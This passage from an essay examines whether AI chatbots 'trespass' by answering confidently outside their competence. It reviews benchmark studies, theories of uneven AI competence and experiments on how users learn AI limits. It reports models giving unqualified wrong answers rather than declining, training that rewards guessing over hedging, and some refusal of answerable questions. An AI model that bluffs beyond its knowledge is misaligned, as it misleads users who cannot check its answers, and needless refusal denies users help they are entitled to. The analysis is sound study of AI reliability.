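The share rose sharply as models grew and as developers trained them further to follow instructions and please human raters. The newer models were right more often, but they also gave many more wrong answers because they had almost stopped avoiding questions, GPT-4 especially. To separate the effect of the extra training from that of size, Zhou and colleagues compared LLaMA and BLOOM models that had the same initial training, with and without the extra training. The versions with it avoided questions much less and were wrong much more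 often.

The models also did not reliably decline more often as questions got harder, the way an expert near the edge of her competence should. They mostly kept answering and made more mistakes. In a second study, people who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones as correct.

The early models often "avoided" a question by producing text that nobody could interpret as an answer, so the drop in avoidance doesn't show that models went from modest to arrogant. When the refined models did avoid a question, they were more likely to explain that they didn't know. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, though too little to make up for the general drop in avoidance. The study left out models that use outside tools or more elaborate reasoning techniques, which are now common.

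More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, August 2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions they should not have been able to answer reliably. Some were about invented people and places, some about events after the model's training data ended, and some about very obscure facts. The rest came with a document with the answer blacked out. The best response was usually to decline or hedge.

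The results differed enormously. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku gave an unqualified wrong answer to about 11% of the questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to about 65%. The newer models were not consistently better, as older and newer models from the same developers in Şenol and colleagues' results show:

| Developer | Older model: unqualified wrong answers | Newer model: unqualified wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
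| Anthropic (small) | Claude 3 Haiku: 11% | Claude 4.5 Haiku: 11% |
| Anthropic (medium) | Claude 4 Sonnet: 13% | Claude 5 Sonnet: 16% |
| OpenAI (small) | GPT-4o mini: 65% | GPT-5.4-mini: 63% |
| Meta | Llama 3 70B: 56% | Llama 4 Maverick: 49% |

Claude 5 Sonnet attempted more questions than its predecessor, and the rise comes with more unqualified right answers too, about 10% against 5%.

Şenol and colleagues also restored the blacked-out answers in the documents, and almost every model then found them. Differences in reading ability therefore don't explain why some models held back and others invented an answer. Some models also held back more on one test than on the other. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth out of 14 on the invented people and places but first on the documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on the invented people and places and eleventh on the documents.

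These figures probably don't match what users of current products see. The researchers switched off web search, tools and extended reasoning, and tested none of the strongest models of 2026. They also classified the responses automatically, and a comparison with human coders on a sample showed that this method exaggerated the differences between models.

Results for stronger models are not much more reassuring. The knowledge test in Artificial Analysis' results penalises wrong answers, so a model scores higher by declining than by answering wrongly. In September 2026 the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, got 67% of the questions right and scored 43. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and declining loses none, then it got about 24% wrong and declined or got partly right only about 9%. Its share on Zhou and colleagues' measure would then be nearly three quarters.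 The same arithmetic gives about 86% for GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in the April results. The most knowledgeable models have probably become somewhat more restrained, but when they lack the right answer they still usually give a wrong one.

### Speaker or instrument

All this counts as trespassing only if a model passes judgment, and there is a serious case that it doesn't. When a kitchen thermometer gives a useless reading in a furnace, we call that a malfunction, not arrogance. Perhaps a chatbot that gives bad legal advice is likewise an instrument used outside its range.

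Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give this view a technical basis. A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next fragment of text from a probability distribution learned from human writing. On their account, the model forms no beliefs as it writes, so its text is not the conclusion of any evaluation. If they are right, Ballantyne's third condition fails in all five cases, and so does the first, since he treats expertise as a status of thinkers.

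The account given by Quattrociocchi and colleagues fits badly with the thermometer comparison, though. A thermometer has a working range that its maker can state, and it malfunctions outside that range. They insist that a false sentence from a language model is not a malfunction, because the same process produces true and false sentences. If chatbots are instruments with a range, someone should be able to state it, and if they have no range, "used out of range" doesn't describe what went wrong.

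The claim that nothing inside a model separates true from false continuations is also contestable. Şenol and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to predict whether they would answer a factual question correctly. This means a model has some usable information about its own reliability, though it doesn't show that the model has beliefs.

Another reply concerns how users experience chatbots. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, agree that chatbots are artefacts, and they class beliefs based on chatbot answers with beliefs formed by reading instruments. But they think that using a chatbot feels different from using other instruments. A chatbot takes follow-up questions, accepts corrections and refers to itself as "I", so users may come to treat it as what the philosopher Don Ihde calls a "quasi-other", something more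 than an object and less than an animal or a person. In March 2023 one of the researchers asked both Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*. Google's answer was 1503 and ChatGPT's was 1802. Both are instruments in the broad sense, but a search engine also returns a list of pages, while a chatbot's answer comes "in the form of telling somebody something", as an article in Communications of the ACM puts it.

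Most philosophers hold that testimony requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack. Some writers have responded by changing the definitions, for instance so that a machine can count as an epistemic authority, meaning a source whose knowledge or ability is superior to ours. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, doubts that new definitions help anyone decide when to rely on an AI. He proposes leaving open whether AI systems are speakers and treating them as if they were human testifiers, much as a scientist uses a model, and using words like "testimony" only within that model.

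A model of this kind is useful if it shares with the real thing the features that a given argument depends on. The argument for discounting requires that a source's reliability varies by subject and that its audience can't check its answers, and both are true of chatbots. The argument for blaming the trespasser also requires that the speaker could have recognised her limits but ignored them, which is doubtful for chatbots. Bell's approach therefore supports using the theory of trespassing to advise listeners, but using it to blame a chatbot would need further argument.

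Even the advice to listeners needs care. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys how people decide whether to believe familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new kind of challenge. Treating a chatbot as a testifier may help a philosopher think about reliance but mislead a user, who might trust the chatbot out of a habit of trusting people who write clearly.

### Whose authority, and who abuses it

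DiPaolo's charge of abused authority has an advantage here, because it doesn't depend on whether a model recognises its limits. But abuse involves breaking an obligation, and if a model has no intentions or other mental states, it is hard to see how it could have obligations. A model that reliably declines legal questions may behave as the obligation requires without having the obligation, just as a lift may be built not to move when it is overloaded.

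Developers clearly can have obligations, and they strongly influence whether a model declines to answer. Zhou and colleagues blame what they call reckless answering on developers who set out to build "never evasive" models. They add that the later stages of training have usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. According to *The Polite Liar*, the people who rate answers during training consistently prefer fluent, assertive ones. Şenol and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks score a refusal the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to build a model that guesses. The gap between Claude and GPT models in their test suggests that developers could choose differently, although the test can't show which training decisions caused the gap.

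A developer accused of abusing expert authority has a weak defense if it replies that it is not an expert in law and never claimed to be. A hospital that lets untrained volunteers wear white coats and advise patients does something wrong, even though it gives no advice itself, because it makes it easy for patients to mistake a volunteer for a doctor. DiPaolo's obligation applies where novices could easily make such a mistake, and the developer decides how easy it is. Warning users to check the answers does not help the developer much either, for the same reason that a stock hedge doesn't.

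The developer has a better defence when it could not have known that the model was weak. Pauling knew he was not an oncologist, but no developer can foresee every question its model will get wrong. If the weakness covers a whole subject that the developer could have tested, failing to test it looks like negligence, which is a different fault from abusing authority. If the weakness is a quirk of wording that nobody had noticed, there may be no fault at all. The obligation also cannot be to decline whenever in doubt. Şenol and colleagues review earlier research which found that models trained on human feedback refuse some questions they could have answered and answer some they should have refused.

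The company that deploys a model for a particular use may bear more of the responsibility than the company that trained it. A firm that offers a chatbot as a legal adviser invites trust that the model may not deserve, and the firm is well placed to check whether the model deserves it.

### A loose sense and a strict one

So far "trespassing" has covered two different things. In the loose sense, a system trespasses whenever it answers confidently beyond its competence. The chemistry model does this when it discusses leases, and so does the model that gets the reworded sum wrong. Zhou and colleagues' measure, which doesn't refer to fields, comes close to counting loose trespasses. A listener who learns that a system trespasses in this sense learns only that it is overconfident, not which answers to doubt.

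In the strict sense, a trespasser carries authority from one field into another, across a boundary that the audience could recognise. *Epistemic neighbors* (Watson 2022) describes experts who do this with their privileged status when they move outside their specialisation. Trespassing in this sense requires authority that belongs to some field, but not a claim to expertise in the new one, as Tyson's remarks on philosophy showed. An AI system that a hospital offers for questions about medication has this kind of authority, and it trespasses strictly if it answers a patient's question about suing the hospital. The patient can notice that the topic has changed and discount the answer.

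A general-purpose chatbot fits the strict sense of trespassing less easily, because companies offer it for help with almost everything. When it moves from chemistry to law, it doesn't leave a field that its users had assigned to it. It could still trespass in the strict sense if users had come to trust it for chemistry in particular, or if published results had given it a reputation in chemistry.

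Premise 1 is easy to accept in the loose sense, as long as "passing judgment" means producing what listeners will take for a judgment. But the argument needs the strict sense, because listeners have a warning before they hear the answer only if the boundary is recognisable. In the strict sense, premise 1 is true only of systems whose competence ends at a boundary their users would notice, such as the one between chemistry and law.

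## Whether AI weaknesses follow the lines between fields

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly on a mix that is half law and half chemistry. Model A gets 95% right in law and 65% in chemistry. Model B gets 80% right in both, because in each field it has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 65% chance on the other half, and nothing marks which questions are which. A listener accepts a model's answers in a field only if it is right more than 75% of the time there. She accepts A's answers on law and ignores those on chemistry, so 95% of the answers she accepts are right, compared with 80% if she had accepted them all. She accepts all of B's answers, and 80% of them are right.

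The two models are equally uneven overall. Each has a 95% chance of success on half the questions and a 65% chance on the rest, so the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.15² = 0.0225 for both. Variance is the sum of a part between fields, which comes from differences between the field averages, and a part within fields. All of A's variance is between law and chemistry, and all of B's is within each field. Premise 2 therefore depends on how much of a real model's variation in success is between fields.

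Knowing the field can be useful even when only a small share of the variance lies between fields. Suppose Model C has a 95% chance of being right on two thirds of the law questions and one third of the chemistry questions, and a 65% chance on the others. It averages 85% in law and 75% in chemistry. Only a ninth of the variance in its chance of being right lies between the fields, but a listener with the same bar still raises the accuracy of the answers she accepts from 80% to 85% by accepting only those on law. In doing so she rejects half the answers, and three quarters of the rejected ones were right.

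A listener could also do better with B if its hard questions shared some recognizable feature other than their field. If they all required calculation, for example, she could ignore B whenever she saw that a question needed it.

### Scores by subject

Recent models do much better in some categories of work than in others. *AcademiClaw* (2026) tested six models on tasks that students set for AI agents. The models averaged 76.9 in language and creativity but 50.6 in STEM reasoning, a gap of 26 points, while the best and worst models were less than 9 points apart overall. GPT-5.4 scored 83.7 on language tasks and 49.4 on applied and domain-specific ones. All six models scored between 23 and 27 on one chemistry olympiad task, which suggests a shared weakness, because random errors would have scattered the scores more.

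A listener could recognise these categories in advance, as she could with Model A. But a category's average also depends on how hard its tasks are, and an easier chemistry task would have narrowed the gap. People already expect olympiad chemistry to be hard. Category averages can't reveal the weak spots that surprise users, which are on questions that don't look hard.

Results for individual questions are more informative. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. More than half the models answered each marketing question correctly, while fewer than half did so on most questions in abstract algebra and high school mathematics. Someone who knew only a question's subject would have had good reason to trust the models' answers less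 in mathematics.

On about a fifth of all questions, stronger AI models were no more likely to succeed than weaker ones, according to a statistical model that Xie and colleagues fitted. The AI models got 17% of these questions right on average, against about 65% of the others. Each question has four options, so 17% is worse than guessing, and something must have drawn the AI models towards particular wrong answers. Wrong answer keys could explain some of this, and real weak spots could explain the rest. These questions were especially common in virology, college chemistry and professional law, and in parts of mathematics and logic.

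Hard questions may not look much different from easy ones. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), structural features of the questions, such as how concrete their vocabulary is, explained about 7% of the variation in difficulty in scientific and technical subjects and about 4% in the others. A specialist might notice other signs of difficulty, but a lay user who relied on features like these would be nearly as badly off as B's listener.

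The models that Xie and colleagues analysed are also a poor guide to current products. The data come from an archived leaderboard, and half the models of known size were small by today's standards. About 98% of the models analysed were variants that the public had made from a fairly small set of base models, so many probably inherited the same gaps.

### Spread within a field

An average score for a whole field can hide differences between its parts. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) found that three models, including GPT-4o, did best on questions about vocabulary and verbs and worst on phonology, the syntax of nouns, and sign languages. Even in their best areas, the models did worse than always giving the most common answer would have done. A linguist would recognise these divisions, but most users would see linguistics as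 one subject and might not know which part their question belonged to.

The results on scientific ideas are harder to interpret. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* describes a test in which models proposed as many distinct, coherent ideas as they could for 155 questions across six scientific fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics and less well in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was strongest in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics. The researchers split physics into four parts, which leaves about 17 questions per category. The best models' counts ranged from very low to very high across questions, so some of the differences between categories are probably luck. The test also counts any idea that another model accepted as coherent and new, whether or not it would work.

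Even if those differences are real, few laypeople could say where condensed matter physics ends and nanoscience begins. Finer divisions between fields can capture more of the variation in a model's competence, but fewer listeners can use them.

Rewording a question can change the result even when the field stays the same, as in the addition sums that models solved in symbols but failed in words. The size of the effect may still depend on the topic. *Caliper* (2026) examined how much five models, some of them small, relied on familiar words when answering questions about cause and effect. With familiar words, accuracy was 21 points higher on stories about vaccines and 12 points higher on stories about smoking, but 9 points lower on stories about water. On nonsensical stories, the average gap for questions about the effects of an intervention was close to zero.

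The models seem to have done well on vaccines and smoking partly because their training had already linked these causes with their effects. It would be misleading to call this a strength in medicine, because the models would not have this help with a medical question about an obscure drug. Larger models may depend less on familiar words.

None of these studies measures how much of a current frontier model's variation in success is between fields and how much is within them, so the share that the example calls for is unknown. The evidence best supports a broad line separating mathematics and technical problem-solving from other fields. It also suggests that success varies substantially within professional law and within linguistics, in ways the name of the field doesn't capture.

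### Scores that rise and fall together

A common objection to the idea that AI weaknesses follow subject lines is that models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test, tend to do well on the others. The research institute Epoch AI publishes an index that combines 39 benchmarks into one score. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum captured about half of the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. Psychologists call a shared dimension of this kind in people's test results a general factor.

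Benchmarks on the same subject seem to agree only modestly more than benchmarks on different subjects. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI sorted 17 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how they ranked the models. The median correlation was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, although one passage of the analysis swaps the two figures.

Newer studies find an even stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation shared by the benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Some of this is because later models are usually better at everything. When Zhu removed the part of each score that the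 release date predicted, the share fell to 59.6%, though the estimate of the drop is very uncertain.

But a general factor is little evidence that any one model is equally good at everything. Suppose ten models all score exactly 30 points lower in chemistry than in law. Their chemistry and law scores then correlate perfectly, and one factor explains all the differences between the models, yet each model has the same kind of weakness as Model A. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has.

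The general factor counts against the idea that AI models are specialists, each with its own field. If models are mostly weak in the same subjects, a listener could learn those subjects once and apply that knowledge to every model. But a second model would be less useful for checking the first, because it would tend to share its weaknesses.

There is still some evidence that models specialise. Epoch AI found a second, much smaller dimension, on which models scored higher if they were good at using tools to complete tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it. Zhu also found that several factors predicted a model's benchmark score better than a single index did, but only with some prediction methods, and the single index was already a strong predictor.

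Xie and colleagues also measured how closely the ranking of models in each subject matched their overall ranking. The median correlation between the models' raw scores in two subjects was 0.92, but the subjects that departed most from the overall ranking did not form neat fields:

| Broad area | Subject close to the overall ranking | Subject further from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Moral disputes: 1.00 | Moral scenarios: 0.90 |
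| Physics | Conceptual physics: 0.99 | High school physics: 0.91 |
| Computing | Computer security: 0.98 | Machine learning: 0.85 |
| Mathematics | High school statistics: 0.95 | College mathematics: 0.44 |

The method pulls each subject towards the common ranking, so it probably overstates the agreement. Even so, the pairs suggest that a model's relative strength can change inside a field. Conceptual physics tests ideas, while high school physics also requires calculation, and Xie and colleagues found the clearest departures from the common ranking in heavily quantitative subjects. Whether a question needs a calculation might be a better guide to a model's relative strength than whether it is about physics.

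### Lines between abilities

A rival view is that a model's weaknesses depend on what a task requires of it, such as remembering, planning or combining conflicting sources, whatever the subject. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, illustrate this with a high jumper. We can predict that an athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three, but we can predict very little if we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts and not how high the bar was.

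Prunty and colleagues took about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Two AI models rated how much each question demanded of each of 18 abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed too much and merged the other 16 into eight groups. They then estimated six AI systems' levels on each group from the questions each system got right and wrong.

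The method can give very different predictions for two questions in the same field. For each ability, take the system's level and subtract the level that the question demands. Call the result the margin. If a question draws on two abilities, with margins m₁ and m₂, its chance of success is

1 / (1 + (e^−m₁ + e^−m₂) / 2),

leaving out a constant that the researchers estimate from the data. Suppose a legal question has a margin of 2 on factual memory and 1 on planning. The chance of success is about 80%. If another legal question needs the same knowledge but much more planning, so that its planning margin is −1, the chance falls to about 41%. Simply averaging the two margins would have given 62%. The formula gives more weight to the weakest ability, so strong knowledge only partly makes up for poor planning.

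The six systems, from Google and OpenAI, had similar profiles. They were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects. Performance varied much more between abilities than between systems. In the consulting case, GPT-4 handled the figures but missed what the interviews implied, which also looks more like a problem with combining information than a gap in business knowledge.

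Prunty and colleagues then asked 410 employees in six areas of work which abilities their tasks required. Each employee chose five important activities, imagined building a robot helper for each, and divided 100 points among the five abilities the robot would need most. Planning, factual memory, working memory, language, and knowing how to carry out procedures got the most points for nearly every activity. If current systems are good at remembering facts and bad at planning, then almost every job includes some work that suits them and some that doesn't, and a job title is a poor guide to which tasks they can do well.

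Ability labels also have problems. Nearly every question in the test drew on both planning and factual memory to some degree, so the systems scored about the same on both, getting 57% of questions involving planning right and 59% of those involving factual memory. To benefit from the method, a listener would have to judge how much planning a question needs, not just whether it needs any. The researchers also don't assume that level 4 on one ability is as demanding as level 4 on another, so the ranking of strengths depends partly on how they wrote the scales. They checked that the method could recover the abilities of simulated systems, but not yet that it predicts success on real workplace tasks.

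There is also little agreement on which abilities to measure. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a related way of rating what test questions demand, notes that one study of language models found three underlying factors and another found only one. *GIM* (2026), which tests tasks that combine several cognitive skills, reports that recent frontier models' scores varied little across seven categories of skill. Nearly every model scored higher on following constraints than on the other skills, but the researchers suspect that this category contained easier prompts. Average scores by ability, like those by subject, therefore depend on how hard the chosen questions are.

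A model can lack an ability it needs for a task even in a subject where it is strong. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising checkmate in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, but they often filled the app with impossible chess positions. In one case the app already included software that could have checked the positions, but the model didn't use it. The researchers attribute this to weak metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work. A user who trusted the model because it was good at software would have got a polished app that didn't do its job. The researchers expect that newer models may already avoid this failure.

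The length of a task is easier for a listener to recognise. If a model has an independent probability p of succeeding at each step, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes 90% of ten-step tasks but only 37% of hundred-step tasks. Mineault and colleagues found that recent models do better on long tasks than this formula implies. But measured by how long a person would need, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are only about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time. By that ratio, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete 80% of tasks only when they take about three hours. The measurements come from coding tasks, so the figures may not hold elsewhere, but a user in any profession can usually tell whether she is asking for an afternoon's work or a week's.

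### What makes competence uneven

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations of the general factor. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. Epoch AI sees Claude's distinctive profile as modest evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. In the contingent world, models would tend to be recognisably weak in fields that no developer invested in, whereas in the deep world they would be weak in the harder fields.

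Shu and Wei (2026) express a similar idea mathematically in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*. Training changes a model in small steps that each reduce its error on the training objective. Shu and Wei calculate what share of each step goes towards each capability. The shares add up to one, so with a fixed training budget, more for one capability means less for the others, unless the capabilities have enough in common that improving one also improves another.

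Suppose ordinary text prediction does almost nothing to teach consistency over a long document, and an objective that does teach it makes up only 1% of the total. Consistency then improves at roughly 1% of the speed it would if that objective had full weight. Shu and Wei predict that making the model larger without widening the objective will not remove the unevenness, but they have not tested this. Their theory doesn't determine whether weak spots follow subjects, because the researcher chooses which capabilities to list. Under the theory, weak spots would follow subjects if the skills within a subject helped one another much more than they helped skills outside it.

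Andrej Karpathy, who popularised the term "jagged intelligence", has pointed to a more specific cause: developers can train models intensively wherever a computer can check the answers. A model can attempt a programming problem thousands of times while software tests each attempt, and training reinforces the ones that pass. There is no comparably easy way to check whether a legal strategy is wise. Models would then improve faster in subjects where most answers are checkable, such as mathematics and programming, which would give listeners a usable line between fields.

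However, the line between strong and weak performance would fall within many subjects. A program can check the date by which a tenant must appeal, but not whether she should appeal. Models trained on checkable answers might therefore be reliable on the deadline in a lawyer's letter but not on the advice. The low scores on STEM reasoning in AcademiClaw don't refute this account, because olympiad problems can remain hard for a model even after a lot of practice on checkable answers.

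The supply of training data is a more likely cause of weak spots that follow the lines between fields. Mineault and colleagues argue that progress concentrates where both data and ways of measuring success are plentiful. In the linguistics study, GPT-4o was more accurate in subfields that were more visible online, as measured by Google search results, with a correlation of 0.72. The study compared only a small number of subfields, and popular topics may also be easier, but the result supports a rule that people could use in advance, that they should trust the model less on topics that few people write about.

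Other gaps in the data would affect every field. Text records people's conclusions much more often than the doubts, checks and changes of mind that led to them. Mineault and colleagues think this is why models learn these habits poorly, and that the benchmarks developers publish rarely test them. A model that learned medicine and law thoroughly from such text might still fail to notice its own mistakes in both.

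The October 2026 experiment in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* identifies a cause that would be even harder for a listener to see. Small neural networks learned a game with a known set of rules. In each round, a network saw four weights placed in five slots. A high total in the first slot switched a hidden mode on, a low total switched it off, and a total in between left it unchanged. The network had to predict the odds for the next round, which depended on the mode. To do this reliably, it needed to know whether the first slot's total was high, low or in between, and to remember earlier rounds.

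Training rewarded only the predictions, so the networks learned to add up the weights only where that improved the predictions. A simple program that read a network's internal state could recover the first slot's total 97–98% of the time, but the other slots' totals only 5–10% of the time. The predictions were almost perfect on average, but in the worst of the specially constructed sequences the error was about as large as if the network had mistaken one mode for the other. Wrong readings clustered near the cutoffs, where a small difference in weight changes the category. When the experimenter also trained the networks to compute the totals, they learned to do so only approximately, and some errors remained even when the networks received the exact totals.

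A language model might learn a tax rule in the same incomplete way by reading about many people's tax bills. It would then give correct answers for most incomes but make mistakes near the thresholds where the rate changes. These mistakes would follow a pattern, but a user would have to know the thresholds to predict them, since the correct answers would also be about tax. The experiment used tiny networks, and whether large language models learn skills this way is still untested.

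## Whether people can learn where an AI is weak

Even if a model's weak spots match categories that people recognise, a listener still has to find out which categories are the weak ones. She can infer most of this from a human expert's job title. With a chatbot, she starts with a guess, sees some answers, and generalises to other questions. Premise 3 holds for a listener without outside help if her guesses are roughly right, or if experience corrects them before she has relied on many bad answers.

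### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. Participants recruited online first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests, ranging from law and literature to reasoning puzzles.

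For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers therefore trained a small language model to find pairs that were likely to change someone's mind, and showed participants mostly those. The resulting 18,972 pairs of estimates show what changes people's beliefs, but not how often beliefs change in ordinary use. The trained model put the average chance of a revision at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

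The revisions followed a pattern. The researchers tested how well different predictors could separate pairs of questions that changed people's beliefs from pairs that did not. The score is the chance that a predictor ranks a random pair of the first kind above a random pair of the second, so guessing scores 50%. A predictor given only whether the model's answer was right scored 60%. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%, and a predictor given the text of the questions scored 81%. People evidently used more than the subject label. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change their view of the model's chances on a question about metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom did not change their view of its arithmetic.

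Sensible inferences can still be wrong. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which positions the players on a football team held after a series of swaps. People then expected it to solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it failed. It also worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got basic arithmetic wrong.

Vafa and colleagues estimated people's beliefs about when a model would be right and compared them with the answers of eight models. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and it can give wrong answers extra weight to represent high stakes. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored worst, at 0.466. For a user who demands 99%, the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379. The researchers conclude that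 larger models can create false confidence.

The reversal rests on a gap of 0.013, measured on 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, so chance may explain part of it. The finding that both scores are low is more robust. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. Both figures imply that people gave these answers, on average, a little over a 60% chance of being right. People were no better at anticipating GPT-4's mistakes than the other model's, although GPT-4 was by far the more capable of the two.

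A better model can be less useful if people can't tell where it is weak. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first soon learn to ask it only for arithmetic. Users of the second see it do multivariable calculus and reasonably assume it can do single-variable calculus too. If they ask equally often about all three, a third of the second model's answers are wrong.

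The participants saw only one answer before they revised their judgments, while real users see hundreds. The survey is therefore better evidence about people's initial judgments than about the ones they form with experience.

### Expecting an AI to struggle where people do

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) identify one assumption that people start from, which they call human projection: that whatever is hard for people is also hard for an AI. To test it, they needed tasks on which the assumption was false. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to adults recruited online and to ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version), and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%, but ChatGPT's success was almost unrelated to a problem's difficulty. It failed about a fifth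 of the problems that nearly every adult could solve, and about a fifth of those that hardly any could.

Other participants then solved ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, earning more for accurate estimates. They put its chances at about 90% on the easiest problems and about 65% on the hardest. ChatGPT's actual success rate was close to 80% throughout, so they trusted it too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones.

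A separate group made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person. Their estimates fell from about 85% to 30% as difficulty rose, about twice as steeply as the estimates for ChatGPT. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may treat an AI as they would treat someone they believe to be very good at maths. Among the tenth of this group who were most optimistic about the other person, the slope was nearly the same as for ChatGPT. The difference between the groups therefore may not mean that people only partly expect machines to struggle with the same problems as humans.

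Each participant then saw one result and revised their estimate. A failure on an easy problem lowered confidence in ChatGPT more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem raised it more than a success on an easy one. A teacher would be right to judge a pupil this way, but for this version of ChatGPT, a failure on an easy problem was no more informative than a failure on a hard one.

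Dreyfuss and Raux tested an old model on school maths problems, and they do not rule out that human difficulty sometimes predicts AI difficulty. Projection is a useful shortcut where the two coincide, as they seemed to for olympiad chemistry in AcademiClaw. It misleads people where the two differ, which is where they most need to learn what the AI can and can't do.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems, and their average predictions were substantially closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies, using easy and difficult versions of 12 types of task, which found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks. Benefit differs from accuracy, since a chatbot can write a perfect thank-you note without saving anybody time.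 But overestimating either one on easy tasks would be harmful, because those are the tasks users are least likely to check.

Projection can also make people too suspicious. Dreyfuss and Raux ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. Half saw mistakes that a person might have made, and half saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on the best baby food is a strange one. The researchers had matched the two kinds of mistakes so that other parents rated them equally useless.

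The strange mistakes reduced trust by about 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Few parents went on to use Dewey, only 1.3% (about six people) of those who had seen strange mistakes and 3.3% (about fifteen) of the others. Parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so those put off by a strange mistake were probably giving up a good source. They had no way of knowing this, because the experiment showed them only mistakes.

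### Sixty tries with the boundary marked

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects these guesses. They divided their maths problems into a blue set and a green set. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets, while people succeeded 78% of the time on blue problems and 23% of the time on green ones, so the best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. Each of 117 participants made 60 decisions, 30 for each colour. Each time, they saw a problem and its colour, assigned it to a person or to the AI, and learned whether their choice had succeeded. At the end they decided who should do ten more problems of each colour.

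This setting was far easier than a chatbot user's because the boundary was visible on every problem, the feedback was immediate and correct, and the AI did not change. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers, as commercial chatbots do. Only 55% of them ended with the best policy, and 34% gave every problem to the AI. The other 58 saw the same AI as a "black box" with no humanlike features, and 73% of them ended with the best policy while 15% gave every problem to the AI.

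Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the errors to people thinking of ability as a single quantity. Someone who sees the AI beat people on the hard green problems concludes that it has more ability, and so must beat them on the easy blue ones too. Bad luck must also have played a part. A participant who split the blue problems evenly would have seen 15 results for people and 15 for the AI, and reliably telling 78% from 66% takes more than 200 of each. But both groups faced the same odds, so luck doesn't explain the difference between them well. With so few participants, the size of that difference is uncertain, but the difference suggests that a product's design affects how well its users learn its limits. Popular chatbots refer to themselves as "I", which probably makes their limits harder to learn.

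*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) finds that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against it. Participants never fully learned the AI's particular strengths and weaknesses. The general factor in benchmark scores does not justify their assumption, because it describes how models differ from one another.

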